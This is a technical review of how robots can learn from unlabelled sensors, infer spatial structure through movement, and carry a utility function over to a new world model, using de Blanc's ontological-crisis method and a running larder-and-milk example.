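These methods assume that the readings vary smoothly, both over time and from one sensor to the next, and that their rates of change are almost linear in the motor signals. They also assume that nothing around the robot changes unless the robot moves, which rules out walking pedestrians and spoiling food. There must also be enough sensors for neighbouring ones to give similar readings. Pierce and Kuipers note that the grouping might fail with only four distance sensors.

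Even when the robot is suitable, the room can mislead the agent, because what it learns about its sensors partly reflects the place where it learned it. In a corridor six metres long and half a metre wide, sensors on opposite sides of the robot often give similar readings, so the agent places them close together. It concludes that the ring is best described in four dimensions, and it finds three primitive actions where the robot has two. In a circular room, the robot can't advance far beside the wall without its distance from the wall changing, so the effect of advancing seems unpredictable and the agent finds nothing it can control. Censi found a related problem in simulation. A robot that always trains in a ten-metre room learns that a wall one metre ahead means a wall nine metres behind.

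The assumption of smooth readings is easier to relax. Olsson, Nehaniv and Polani, in *From Unknown Sensors and Actuators to Actions Grounded in Sensorimotor Perceptions*, replace the average difference between two sensors *X* and *Y* with the information distance

$$d(X,Y)=H(X\mid Y)+H(Y\mid X).$$

*H*(*X* | *Y*) is the number of bits still needed, on average, to determine *X* once *Y* is known. Suppose a larder has two identical scales, but one is wired backwards, so it reads 0 when the other reads 1 and vice versa. Their average difference is as large as it can be, but their information distance is zero because either reading determines the other.

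Olsson and colleagues used this measure on a physical robot. The robot first moved at random and built a map in which sensors that share a lot of information lie close together. It then tried out its motors and recorded how each setting moved the image across its visual sensors. For example, lowering the head makes the image flow upwards. A regular relation like this between an agent's actions and changes in its sensory input is called a sensorimotor contingency. The robot learned enough of these to perform basic visually guided movements, though the researchers were not aiming for high-performance tracking. Other researchers have used sensorimotor contingencies to infer how many dimensions space has.

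*Learning Predictive Models of a Depth Camera* describes a system that learned to predict the output of more complicated hardware, a depth camera, from the commands sent to a robot arm. It again started from uninterpreted actions and observations.

### Places and objects

People usually define goals in terms of places and things rather than distances to walls, and Kuipers's group later tried to get agents to learn about places and things too. *Bootstrap learning of foundational representations* (Kuipers, Beeson and colleagues, 2006) describes a series of methods in which simple, general learning provides the basis for more specialised learning.

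One method groups a robot's raw sensor readings around a set of typical examples. The robot then learns to move to the spot where its reading best matches one of these examples, and from there to the next such spot. In simulation, this cut a navigation task from about 300 small movements to as few as nine larger ones.

A second method lets a robot learn to tell apart places that look alike. The robot clusters its sensor images, which inevitably puts some different places in the same cluster. It then explores and builds a map consistent with the order in which it met the clusters. The map shows which place each image came from, and the robot uses those places as labels to learn the small differences that the clustering missed. In two real environments, one of them an office corridor, it learned to recognise every place correctly from a single image.

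The robot identifies objects by their movement. It divides its surroundings into a grid and notes which cells are occupied. A cell that it has once confidently seen empty can't be part of the fixed surroundings, so anything that later appears there is a candidate object. The robot tracks these candidates, learns the shapes of those that have stable ones, and sorts them into types. This method starts from a later stage than the 1997 work, because the researchers supplied the grid. At first, the robot also treats anything that hasn't moved as part of the building. A bottle that was on the larder shelf before the robot arrived would count as part of the shelf until somebody picked it up, although Kuipers and colleagues expect that a robot could later recognise a motionless object by its resemblance to a known type.

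Kuipers and colleagues conclude that their robot's concepts of particular places and objects refer to them through the robot's own sensors and actions. This is a reply to critics of artificial intelligence, who have argued that a robot's concepts refer to things only because a programmer gave them that meaning. If Kuipers and colleagues are right, a learned concept can keep referring to the same thing without a human label. But if a designer states a goal using the word "milk", someone still has to connect that word to the robot's concept of a particular bottle of milk.

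### Goals that need no interpretation

Some tasks avoid this difficulty because they are defined only in terms of the readings. An agent can try to predict its next reading, or notice when a prediction fails, without knowing what the reading means. It can also remember a reading and try to return to it, which roboticists call servoing. In *Bootstrapping bilinear models of robotic sensorimotor cascades*, Censi and Murray proposed servoing as a test that takes the same form for very different sensors.

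Censi's thesis considers cameras, range-finders and "field samplers". A field sampler measures the strength of something at a set of points around the robot, so it can represent a smell or temperature sensor. The readings of all three change in similar ways as the robot moves, and Censi approximates them with one model:

$$\dot y_s=\sum_{v,i}M_{svi}\,y_v\,u_i.$$

Here *y<sub>v</sub>* is the reading of sensor element *v*, *u<sub>i</sub>* is a motor command, and *M<sub>svi</sub>* is their combined effect on the rate of change of element *s*. The model is exact for field samplers in a fixed environment and approximate for the other two. The agent learns the model by moving at random and averaging the product of one element's deviation from its mean, another element's rate of change and the command. The result depends on the agent's body, its surroundings and the commands it happened to try,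 but the agent can estimate the effects of the last two separately and remove them.

To return to a remembered reading, the agent chooses commands that the model predicts will shrink the gap between that reading and the current one. Censi proves that the gap never grows if the model is exact. Reaching the goal from nearby requires a further technical condition, and the proof does not cover vehicles that can't move sideways, such as cars. Censi and Murray's later *Bootstrapping bilinear models of Simple Vehicles* (2015) supports the approach with simulations and experiments that used no parameter tuning and no features designed by hand for each sensor.

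Servoing still requires choosing how to measure the gap. Suppose a robot remembers a shelf that held 1 kilogram of milk at 4 degrees. A shelf with the same load at 6 degrees is 2 away from that memory, and an empty shelf at 4 degrees is 1 away, so the robot prefers the empty shelf. If an engineer switches the scale to grams, the empty shelf is 1,000 away and the robot prefers the loaded one, even though the scale still measures the same thing.

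Censi avoids this by measuring the gap relative to how much the readings normally vary, separately and together:

$$\left\|P^{-1/2}(y-y^{*})\right\|,$$

where *y*\* is the remembered reading and *P* is the covariance matrix of the readings. This distance stays the same under any invertible linear change to the readings, including a change of units. It does so only if the remembered reading undergoes the same change. Someone has to convert the 1 kilogram in the robot's memory to 1,000 grams, or take the robot back to a suitable shelf to record a new reading. After a sensor replacement there may be no formula for the conversion, and going back may be the only option.

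For the larder robot, the effect of servoing depends on when the robot took the reading. If it recorded "full" before it had a smell sensor, a brick satisfies the goal. If it recorded "full" together with the smell signal for fresh milk, a brick no longer does, and the robot behaves as if its goal were fresh milk. Some designers would be happy with that, but others might have accepted sour milk too, which a single remembered reading can't express. The goal is still an observation goal, so a brick that smelled of fresh milk would satisfy it.

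Most tasks that people care about aren't specified as sensor readings the agent remembers. Censi's example is "fetch me a beer from the fridge". To set that task, an engineer would first have to define the beer, the fridge and the fetching in terms of raw readings. The same is true of "keep milk in the larder".

### What the larder robot could learn

Suppose the smell sensor arrives without a label and gives one of two signals, A or B. Signal A happens to mean fresh milk, but the robot doesn't know that. Over many days it would find these frequencies:

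| | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|
| Scale full | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Scale empty | 0 | 0.2 |

Pierce and Kuipers's grouping method doesn't help with only two channels. Each is the other's nearest neighbour, so the distance between them is always less than twice the nearest-neighbour distance, and the method always groups them together. The information distance between them is about 1.25 bits, compared with 1.72 if they were unrelated, so the new sensor is clearly related to the scale. But this distance would be the same if A and B were swapped, so the agent can't use it to tell which signal goes with milk.

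A robot that already has the right model can do much better. Suppose its designers gave it the four states of the larder and their probabilities, and it knows the sensor is noiseless. Signal A occurs half the time and never when the scale is empty. Fresh milk has a probability of 0.5, and no other combination of states with a loaded scale adds up to that, so A must mean fresh milk.

The robot can also find out by acting, which is quicker. When the scale reads "empty", the robot restocks anyway, and it knows that restocking always yields fresh milk. If it then receives signal A, it can conclude that B means there is no fresh milk. If the goal is fresh milk, the sensor is worth the full 0.18 after one ordinary trip to the shop. An unlabelled sensor is therefore a minor problem for a robot that already has the relevant state in its model and knows an action that brings it about.

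A robot that built its model from raw signals has three combinations of readings and a record of what its actions do to them, but no state called "fresh milk". Restocking always leads to "full" with A. If the robot then does nothing for long enough, the signal changes to B while the scale still reads "full". Putting a brick on a bare shelf leads straight to "full" with B. If the robot remembers what it did, it can distinguish its own bricks from sour milk, although their readings are the same. This is a good model of the larder, and the robot could use it to produce signal A at any time.

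The model doesn't show whether signal A is worth bringing about. Laflaquière (2018) notes that unsupervised methods have difficulty relating the statistics of sensory input to its meaning without prior knowledge, and proposes that some of the meaning lies in how an agent can transform the input by acting. That helps to distinguish something the robot can restock from something it can't, but not to work out what the designers wanted. Two robots could have the same sensors, larder and history, even though one robot's designers would accept sour milk and the other's would not. If the robots learn only from their raw signals, they end up with identical models, and no amount of further exploration will reveal which of them should go to the shop when the milk goes sour.

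## Which facts about the world look the same through any set of senses?

A robot that learns only from raw signals can discover some facts about the world that don't depend on how its sensors encode them, though it can't discover which readings its designers care about. The best-studied of these facts concern space. From very different kinds of input, a robot can work out how many dimensions it moves in and which movements bring it back to where it was. A goal stated in terms of such spatial facts is more likely to survive a change of senses than one stated in terms of sensor readings.

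### Changes that a movement can undo

Your sensations change when a ball rolls to the left, and also when it turns from red to green. In *Science and Hypothesis*, the French mathematician Henri Poincaré asked how anyone learns that the first is a change of position and the second a change of state. He answered that you can undo the first by moving. If you turn your eyes or walk after the ball, you get the old sensations back, but no movement will bring back the red. Later writers call changes of the first kind compensable.

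Compensation also explains how two displacements that look nothing alike can be the same. If a red ball and a blue box each move a metre to the left, the two changes in sensation may have nothing in common except that the same step by the observer undoes both. Poincaré concluded that a being that could not move would never acquire the idea of space.

What a moving being learns still depends on its world. Poincaré imagined a sphere that is hot at the centre and cold at the edge, where everything, including the inhabitants, shrinks as it cools. The inhabitants could also compensate for changes by moving, but their movements would differ from ours, and they would arrive at a non-Euclidean geometry.

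The test also rules out some changes as non-spatial. Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering space*, point out that an agent can change its input by altering a sensor's sensitivity, and that nothing in the environment normally produces the same effect. A change counts as spatial only if the agent and the environment can each cause it.

The larder robot shows a weakness in the test. When the scale reads "empty", the robot can go to the shop, restock and get the reading "full" back. If compensation were the only criterion, restocking would count as a movement, and an empty shelf would count as a change in the larder's position. The mathematical versions of Poincaré's idea avoid this by assuming that the agent's commands control only its own body, which is a large assumption for a robot whose job is to change things.

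### The sensorimotor account and its critics

In *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, O'Regan and Noë (2001) based a theory of perception on sensorimotor contingencies, the laws governing how movements change sensory input. In their view, seeing is a way of exploring the world that relies on a practical grasp of these laws, and it differs from hearing because the two follow different laws. For example, closing your eyes blanks out the image but doesn't affect sounds, while turning your head changes the delay between a sound reaching one ear and the other.

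"A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness" compares the brain to engineers who are steering a remote-controlled underwater vessel around the wreck of the Titanic when a sea monster mixes up the cables. The engineers can no longer make sense of the lights and dials, but they can work out what each control does by pressing buttons and watching what changes.

Some laws relating movement to sensation hold however the receptors are arranged or wired. If your eye moves along a very long straight line, the line's image keeps falling on the same receptors, so the pattern of stimulation doesn't change. This would still be true if the retina were crumpled or the optic nerve randomly rewired.

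The main philosophical objection is that people can have visual experiences without doing anything, as when they dream or picture a face with their eyes shut. *Is perceiving bodily action?* (Aizawa, 2019) argues that research on paralysis strongly challenges the claim that perceiving is a bodily action. Prinz (2006) concludes that action affects vision without being part of what vision is.

O'Regan and Degenaar, in *What is the brain doing in the sensorimotor theory?*, reply that the theory requires only potential action. A dancer who pauses is still dancing, and a perceiver who keeps still can be ready for what would happen if they moved. In O'Regan and Block (2012), *Discussion of J. Kevin O'Regan's "Why Red Doesn't Sound Like a Bell"*, the philosopher Ned Block objects that this kind of reply replaces activity with knowledge, and he asks which laws are supposed to determine an experience.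 He cites an experiment in which people reached for blocks and gripped them about as accurately at 70 degrees from the line of sight as at 5 degrees, although conscious vision is roughly ten times worse at 70. Some laws linking vision to action therefore seem to have little to do with how things look. O'Regan answers that every law the brain is tuned to counts, and that being able to grasp a block you can barely make out is part of what peripheral vision is like. This answer accounts for the experiment, but it makes it hard to think of a law that could count against the theory.

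This dispute is about what experience consists of. An agent that needs to interpret its inputs can rely on the weaker claim that moving around is a good way to find out what those inputs depend on. Prinz's position does not contradict this claim.

### What a change of encoding can't alter

Philipona, O’Regan and colleagues (2003), in *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors*, made the point about straight lines general. Their agent sends a motor command *M* while the environment is in state *E*, and it receives the input

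$$S=\varphi(M,E).$$

The function φ combines the effects of the body, the sensors and the physics of the world. The agent knows *M* and *S* but has no direct access to *E* or φ.

Now consider a transformation *f* that rearranges the pairs (*M*, *E*), sending each pair to exactly one pair and leaving none out. Some of these transformations make no difference to the input. Together they form the set

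$$\Gamma(\varphi)=\{f:\ \varphi(f(M,E))=\varphi(M,E)\ \text{for all } M,E\}.$$

This set is a group, which means that applying two of its transformations in a row, or undoing one, always gives a transformation in the set.

Suppose an engineer re-encodes the input with a function *h*. If *h* is invertible, so that the old input can always be recovered from the new one, then two inputs are equal after re-encoding exactly when they were equal before. The same transformations therefore go unnoticed, and

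$$\Gamma(h\circ\varphi)=\Gamma(\varphi).$$

Philipona and colleagues also state the converse. If two sets of sensors have the same group, some invertible re-encoding turns the input of one into the input of the other. The group therefore retains everything about φ that doesn't depend on the encoding. The function *h* can also represent a new set of sensors, if they give access to the same information.

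Their example is a light sensor in a world with one small lamp. The readings depend on how the sensor was built, but any two points at the same distance from the lamp give the same reading. The points with equal readings therefore form concentric spheres, and rotating the sensor's position around the lamp doesn't change the reading. A sensor that reports the logarithm of the brightness has the same spheres. A sensor that gives its maximum reading everywhere within a metre of the lamp merges the inner spheres, so it provides less information.

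Of the 24 ways to rearrange the larder's four states, six leave the scale's reading unchanged, because they only shuffle fresh milk, sour milk and the brick among themselves. A scale wired backwards has the same six. The smell sensor alone has a different six, which shuffle sour milk, the brick and the bare shelf, so replacing the scale with the smell sensor is not a re-encoding. With both sensors, only two rearrangements leave the readings unchanged: leaving everything alone, and swapping sour milk with the brick. In general, adding a channel keeps only those transformations that also leave the new channel's reading unchanged.

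### A rat's head with scrambled nerves

Most members of the group are of little use to an agent, which can't rearrange the environment at will. Philipona and colleagues look for those that act separately on the body and the environment, with one part *g*<sub>1</sub> that changes the command and another part *g*<sub>2</sub> that changes the surroundings:

$$\varphi(g_1(M),g_2(E))=\varphi(M,E).$$

This is Poincaré's compensation in symbols. If you and all the furniture move a metre to the left, everything looks the same as before.

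They tested part of the theory on a simulated rat's head. It had two eyes with 40 light-sensitive cells each, two ears that measured loudness, and four whiskers on each side, which gave 90 signals in all. A random matrix mixed these into 300 numbers, the algorithm's only input. Another random matrix turned the algorithm's 300 outputs into 16 settings. Six of these moved and turned the head, and each eye had three for its direction, one for its pupil and one for its eyelids. The only other objects in the simulated world were nine small light sources.

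The algorithm worked with small changes around a single starting posture, in three steps.

1. The lights stayed still while the algorithm varied its commands. The input could change in 14 independent ways. Two of the 16 settings had dropped out because, for each eye, narrowing the pupil and lowering the lids have the same effect on the total light.
2. The algorithm held its command constant while the lights moved. The input now changed in 27 independent ways, three for each of the nine lights.
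3. The algorithm looked for changes that appeared in both steps. The two sets together spanned only 35 dimensions, so they had 14 + 27 − 35 = 6 in common.

A rigid object can move in six ways in ordinary space, sliding in three directions and turning about three axes. When the algorithm sent the commands that produced the six corresponding changes in its input, the whole head moved rigidly. The other eight ways of changing the input came from the eyes, and no movement of the lights could reproduce them.

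This result is striking because the algorithm couldn't tell an eye from a whisker, but it depended on someone keeping the lights still during the first step. The theory also requires that, while the body is still, different states of the environment produce different inputs, at least within some range. The larder robot fails that condition because sour milk and a brick give it identical readings. Each of the six commands also mixed sliding with turning. To separate them, an algorithm has to compare the results of doing two movements in both orders, since the order doesn't matter for two slides but usually does for two turns. Philipona and colleagues were only beginning to experiment with this.

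### An agent that mistakes pitch for space

The simplest agent in *Space as an Invention of Active Agents* (Terekhov and O'Regan, 2016) has one light sensor, which a muscle slides back and forth inside its body. The agent senses how far the muscle has moved the sensor, but only on its own distorted scale. It scans the scene, the scene shifts, and it scans again. It then pairs each muscle position from the first scan with the position that gives the same light reading in the second.

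These pairs form a function from old muscle positions to new ones. A shift of a given size produces the same function whatever is in the scene, so the function represents the displacement separately from the thing displaced.

The simulated version of the agent had nine light sensors on a square retina that slid in two dimensions. It learned 8,281 such functions from a scene of 200 lights. It could then recognise a displacement it knew when a square, triangle or star moved instead of a circle, and distinguish a circle that had only moved from one that had also been stretched. It could also combine the functions for several jumps in a row to tell whether those jumps had taken it to the same place as a single direct jump, even though the scenery had changed.

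The properties such an agent treats as spatial depend on what its body can do. The simulated retina could slide but not turn, so the agent treated position as spatial and orientation as a property like colour. If the agent could stretch its retina, and its surroundings often stretched too, it would treat stretching as a kind of displacement. Terekhov and O'Regan note that their method would need improvement for an agent that walks, because the same leg movement can leave it in many different places.

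Terekhov and O'Regan also describe an agent that never encounters space. It hears notes and chords through a single hair cell, and it can adjust the cell's stiffness to change the pitch the cell responds to. When a pianist transposes a chord, the agent can retune the cell and get its old input back. The method works as before, but the agent's "places" are now pitches and its "distances" are musical intervals. They use this example to argue that our own idea of space might be a construction of our perceptual system. A goal such as "go back to where you were" could have the same mathematical form in this agent and in a robot on wheels but refer to entirely different things.

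### Learning positions by predicting

Engineers today usually train robots differently from either of these methods, by having a neural network learn from a stream of experience. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz (2019), in *Unsupervised Emergence of Egocentric Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction*, asked whether such a network would learn spatial structure on its own. They trained a network to predict the next sensory input from the current motor state, the current input and the next motor state. The network first converted each motor state into a short code, usually of three numbers, and nothing in the training rewarded it for making that code spatial.

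They tried this in a simple grid world and in a simulated room, where an arm with three segments carried a camera that supplied 768 numbers at a time. They ran each experiment 50 times under each of three conditions:

| When the surroundings moved | What the code captured in the grid world |
|---|---|
| During each movement of the sensor | nothing spatial |
| Never | which positions are close together |
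| Between one pair of readings and the next | which positions are close together, and the regular spacing between them |

The results in the room were broadly similar. In the third condition, the network learned to give the same code to different motor states that put the sensor in the same place, and to represent equal steps in space as equal steps in the code. This makes sense because a network that treats two motor states as equivalent can predict from one what the sensor would detect in the other. When the room never moved, the network sometimes gave two similar-looking spots the same code, but this error disappeared when the room shifted from time to time.

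The code represented only the position of the agent's own sensor relative to its fixed base. The camera couldn't turn, and the network didn't represent where anything else was. The code also matched real positions only after allowing for uniform stretching and slanting, so a step to the left and an equally long step forward could have different lengths in the code.

### What a goal gains from this

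Suppose a robot's goal is to return to a certain spot after each trip. If engineers scramble its camera's pixels, or replace the camera with another that gives the same information, the invariance theorem guarantees that the same structure of movements can still be found. The robot can relearn which movements cancel each other out and which lead to the same place. Only the encoding has changed, so the robot needs no new facts about the world.

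But the structure doesn't identify the spot. Poincaré noted that space is homogeneous, meaning a movement has the same properties wherever you make it, so an agent that has relearned all the laws of movement still can't deduce from them which place its goal was about. It needs another way to keep track of the place during the upgrade. The robot might stand on the spot while the engineers work, or keep a record of its distance from a wall that it can recognise with either set of sensors. An arm like Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz's has an advantage because its code for a position depends on the motor state. If engineers replace the camera with a microphone and leave the motors and the code alone, "hold the sensor there" still refers to the same place.

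The theorem does not cover a sensor that reveals more than the old ones, because such a sensor makes the group smaller. Whether a goal about places survives then depends on which transformations are lost. Adding a third ear to the simulated rat would do no harm, since an ear also registers no change when the head and all the sources of sound move together. Adding a compass would do harm, because moving the lights does not affect it. A turn that changes the rat's heading would no longer match any movement of the lights, and the six shared dimensions would fall to five. The rat would still live in the same space, but an algorithm that relied on this test alone would stop counting that turn as a movement in it.

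These methods help less with most of the goals that designers care about. They set aside changes of state, such as milk going sour. They also can't distinguish a diamond from a good glass copy, or a person from a convincing recording, if the agent's senses give the same readings for both. A better sensor would reveal the difference, but it wouldn't show which of the two the goal was about.

### From places towards objects

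Philipona and colleagues described extracting objects as their ultimate goal, but later researchers have made more progress with movement. In *A Formal Account of Structuring Motor Actions With Sensory Prediction*, Godon, Argentieri and Gas (2020) removed the need for a fixed base. Their simulated agent moved freely over a photograph, which it saw through a camera of 100 pixels in random order. It could stay put, take a step in any of four directions or make a quarter turn either way. For each action, it learned which pixel's value would turn up at which other pixel.

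By combining these predictions, the agent discovered that some actions undo each other, that a step forward and a step left can come in either order, and that four quarter turns in the same direction bring it back to where it started. This partly separates sliding from turning, which the rat's algorithm could not do. When the researchers removed an action, the agent could find a substitute. For example, instead of stepping left, it could turn clockwise, back up and turn again. From most starting points, it learned an action's effects in fewer than four tries, but over a patch of plain sky it could need as many as 35. The theory assumes that every action can be reversed, by a sequence of other actions if necessary, and the agent had nothing to pick up or break.

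Laflaquière, Hemion and colleagues (2018), in *Grounding Perception*, did try to identify objects, which they treated as parts of the world that keep their internal layout when they appear somewhere else. Their agent moved a small sensor over a flat grid containing three square patterns, each 20 cells wide. Between scenes, the patterns changed places and the background sometimes changed at random. The agent recorded how reliably each movement led from one reading to another, then grouped readings that reliably led to each other. Three of the groups corresponded to the three patterns. A fourth, much less predictable group was what remained of the original background.

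For this agent, an object is a set of readings linked by movements. The agent can therefore recognise a pattern in a new position, but the patterns in the simulation never turned or changed, and the researchers present the simulation as preliminary. The object is also tied to the senses the agent had when it learned the pattern. A new sense could split one learned object into two, as the smell sensor split the larder's "full" reading, and a goal about the old object could then apply to either.

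## How can a utility function be moved from an old world model to a new one?

When an agent replaces its world model, its utility function still refers to the states of the old one. The obvious remedy is to match each new state to an old one and give it the old state's utility. De Blanc's 2011 procedure does this for small models whose sensors stay the same. It needs only a small change to handle an added sensor, but in the larder example most designers would not want the result.

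### De Blanc's translation

The procedure applies to finite-state models, which have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a state, and that state produces a reading. Two kinds of matrix describe such a model completely, and both have one column for each state. In the transition matrix *T<sup>x</sup>*, the column lists the probabilities of the next state after action *x*. In the output matrix *A*, it lists the probabilities of the readings. A subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

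The translation is a map φ from new states to old ones. It is stochastic, so it can divide a new state among several old ones. If φ<sub>ij</sub> is the probability that new state *j* corresponds to old state *i*, the new utility function is

$$U'(j)=\sum_i U(i)\,\phi_{ij},$$

or *U*∘φ for short. Every new utility is therefore an average of old ones and can't fall outside their range. If a better sensor reveals that some of the milk is poisoned, a robot that scores milk as 1 and no milk as 0 can't score the poison below a bare shelf.

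De Blanc wants φ to meet three requirements:

1. It depends only on the structure of the two models, and the names of the states make no difference.
2. If the models are isomorphic, meaning identical except for the names of their states, φ matches each state with its counterpart.
3. If the models are nearly isomorphic, φ is nearly such a match.

The third requirement is the useful one, because an agent whose new model is identical to its old one has nothing to translate. De Blanc justifies it by arguing that both models describe the same reality, so they should resemble each other.

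To make "nearly" precise, de Blanc adds a second map from old states to new ones, here called ψ, and measures how well each model can simulate the other. The agent can predict the effect of an action in the new model by translating its state with φ, applying the old transition matrix and translating back with ψ. It then compares this roundabout prediction with the new model's own, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence

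$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

where *p* is the distribution treated as true and *q* is the approximation. If *p* is certain of an outcome to which *q* gives a probability of one half, the divergence is 1 bit. If *q* rules that outcome out, the divergence is infinite. For two matrices, *D* is the sum over their columns. The agent chooses φ and ψ to minimise

$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\|\psi T_0^x\phi)+D(A_1\|A_0\phi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\|\phi T_1^x\psi)+D(A_0\|A_1\psi).$$

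The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each of the two output terms, so the matrix sizes don't match for multiplication, but the paper's text describes the terms in the form used here.

### The corridor with a fifth place

De Blanc tested the criterion on the corridor that turns out to have five places instead of four. The agent can step left or right, can recognise only the two ends, and wants to stand at the right end. A hill-climbing program started from random maps and kept making small improvements. The best of ten runs gave this translation:

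| New place | Corresponding old place | New utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The agent should still stand at the right end, as de Blanc thought. The only other answer de Blanc found at all plausible was to stand one step short of the end, since the corridor is longer than expected. The uncertainty about the middle place doesn't affect this goal. If the agent had wanted to stand in old place 2, it would now score new place 2 as 1 and the middle place as about 0.5.

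The readings alone determine how this goal carries over to the new model. Only one place in each model produces the reading "right end", so *A*<sub>0</sub>φ can match *A*<sub>1</sub> exactly only if φ sends the new right end to the old one. In the middle, three new places give the same reading, so the effects of actions matter too, and no map fits perfectly. In the old model, a step right from place 2 always leads to place 3. Predicting the same step through the new model gives place 3 a probability of only about 0.62, a divergence of roughly 0.7 bits.

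De Blanc observes that an agent can translate a state into the other model and back and nearly recover the original. Each old place returns to itself with a probability of at least 0.85, but the new middle place does so with a probability of only 0.28. This loss matters less for an old goal, which needs only the old distinctions, than for anything the agent wants to do with its better model.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is intractable for large models. Even in the corridor, the program found several local optima, which are maps that no small change improves, though a better map exists. De Blanc leaves continuous models and models with time steps of different lengths to others.

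Readers raised further doubts in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong. One reader asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which changes if *p* and *q* are swapped. Another thought it premature to look for algorithms before solving the philosophical problems. The asymmetry matters less than it seems to, because each model is treated in turn as the true one and the total is the same whichever model is new. But the divergence also gives a translation an infinite penalty for ruling out something that happens, and this matters a great deal in the larder example.

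### A larder with more readings

De Blanc's criterion requires both models to have the same readings. If the designers add a sensor and keep the old ones, they can meet this requirement simply by ignoring the new readings while fitting φ. The larder robot can treat "full with a smell of fresh milk" and "full without it" as the single reading "full" by adding their probabilities. It can then compare the two models on the old readings and on the effects of its actions.

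Suppose a simpler robot's old model has only two states, "milk" and "no milk", and in that model the scale always reads "full" for milk and "empty" otherwise. The robot's utility for milk is 1. After getting the smell sensor, it learns a new model with the four states used earlier: fresh milk, sour milk, a brick and a bare shelf. Its only action is to try to pour away whatever is on the shelf, which removes either kind of milk but leaves a brick in place.

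The scale reads "full" for both fresh and sour milk, and pouring out either one leaves the shelf bare. The best φ therefore maps both to "milk", and both get a utility of 1. The designers have to decide whether sour milk should get that utility.

The brick is harder, because the robot can distinguish it from sour milk only by pouring. Let *x* be the probability with which φ sends the brick to "milk", and *b* the probability with which ψ sends "no milk" to the brick. Once the other entries take their best values, the criterion comes to

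$$\log_2\frac1x+\log_2\frac1b+4\log_2\frac1{1-b}+\log_2\frac1{1-bx}.$$

The first term comes from *D*(*A*<sub>1</sub>‖*A*<sub>0</sub>φ). It favours counting the brick as "milk", because both read "full". The last term comes from comparing *T*<sub>0</sub> with φ*T*<sub>1</sub>ψ for pouring. It favours counting the brick as "no milk", because in the old model a shelf with no milk still has none after pouring, and counting the brick as "milk" would break that rule. The two middle terms depend only on *b*. They arise because pouring leaves the brick in place in the new model but always leads to "no milk" in the old one, so ψ has to give the brick some share of "no milk".

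The total is lowest, at about 3.9 bits, when *x* = 1 and *b* = 1/6, so the sensor reading determines how the brick is mapped. Splitting the brick evenly between the two old states gives a total of about 4.8 bits. Mapping it entirely to "no milk" gives an infinite total, because in the old model a shelf with no milk never reads "full". The translated goal therefore gives a brick the same utility as fresh milk, even though the robot knows that bricks don't pour.

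The answer also depends on how many actions the robot has, because the criterion counts the readings once but adds a set of transition terms for every action. Suppose the robot can also siphon off the milk, sponge it up and so on, and each of these actions removes milk but has no effect on a brick. With up to four such actions, the brick's utility stays at 1. With five it falls to 0.83, and with ten to 0.40. The brick hasn't changed, and a person would need only one good test to tell that it isn't milk. De Blanc warns that the criterion is ad hoc, and I think this is another reason not to trust the exact numbers it produces.

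A method based on frequencies gives no better answer. The essay *Generalised models as a category* treats models as sets of features with probabilities attached. It translates between them with relations, which can link one state to several others. The probability of any set of states in one model must be no greater than the total probability of the states linked to it in the other. In the old larder model, "milk" had a probability of 0.8, the same as a "full" reading. In the new model, fresh and sour milk have a combined probability of only 0.7, so the relation must link the brick to "milk" as well. It may also link the brick to "no milk", so the brick's utility remains undetermined.

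If the smell sensor replaces the scale, the two models have no readings in common, so the robot has to rely on its actions to match their states. That might be enough in the corridor, since repeated steps to the right end in the same place whatever the agent sees. Pouring alone isn't enough in the larder, because in the old model it leads to "no milk" from either state and so can't show which new states correspond to "milk". Restocking would at least identify fresh milk, because it leads to that state.

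### Does the agent have to give up its old model?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has objected that an agent of the usual theoretical kind would never face this problem. If its designers write its prior (its beliefs before any evidence) and its utility function in the same ontology, the agent can never abandon that ontology. When observations surprise it, it either becomes more and more confused or explains them using the concepts it already has. A robot that knows only about milk might treat the brick as a kind of milk that doesn't pour. Its utility function still applies either way, though Christiano accepts that it may no longer fit the world as the designers intended.

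De Blanc's paper contains a reply to this objection. De Blanc expects that, in practice, an agent will have a probability distribution over many ontologies from the start. The designers would write the utility function for one ontology, and a program would translate it to all the others before the agent was switched on. Such an agent never abandons its prior, but the translation still has to be right. The objection is also weaker when the sensors change, because a prior over sequences of "full" and "empty" assigns no probability to a smell. Someone has to extend the prior and decide what the utility function applies to afterwards.

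### Matching states by their consequences

De Blanc's criterion borrows from bisimulation, a test from computer science of whether two systems behave alike. *ExTra* (2019), a paper on reusing what an agent learned in one task to explore another, describes bisimilar states as those with the same long-term behaviour. Each action must earn the same reward in both states and lead with the same probabilities to states that are themselves bisimilar.

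Exact matches are rare, so researchers use a distance. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes*, define one between states of two different models, which may have different states and actions. It adds the difference in immediate reward to the distance between the states likely to follow, multiplied by a discount factor γ below 1. If the agent carries its best old policy over, treating each new state as the nearest old one and choosing the closest matching actions, then its loss in any state is at most

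$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\max_{s'}\min_{s}\,d(s,s'),$$

where *s* is an old state and *s′* a new one. With γ = 0.9, the agent can lose up to 20 times the largest mismatch, so a translation has to be close everywhere before this guarantee is worth much.

In the larder, this distance leads to the opposite conclusion about the brick. If the brick scores 0, it is at distance 0 from "no milk", because pouring changes neither. If it scores 1, it keeps scoring 1 each time the robot pours, while milk scores once and is gone. With γ = 0.9, the brick is then at distance 9 from "milk" and 10 from "no milk". So the new model stays closest to the old one if the brick scores 0. The scale's readings, which determined the result under de Blanc's criterion, don't affect this distance.

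But the robot can't compute the distance until someone has assigned the brick a reward, which is what the translation was supposed to provide. Designers can therefore use Tao and colleagues' distance to check a proposed translation or compare several, but not to produce one.

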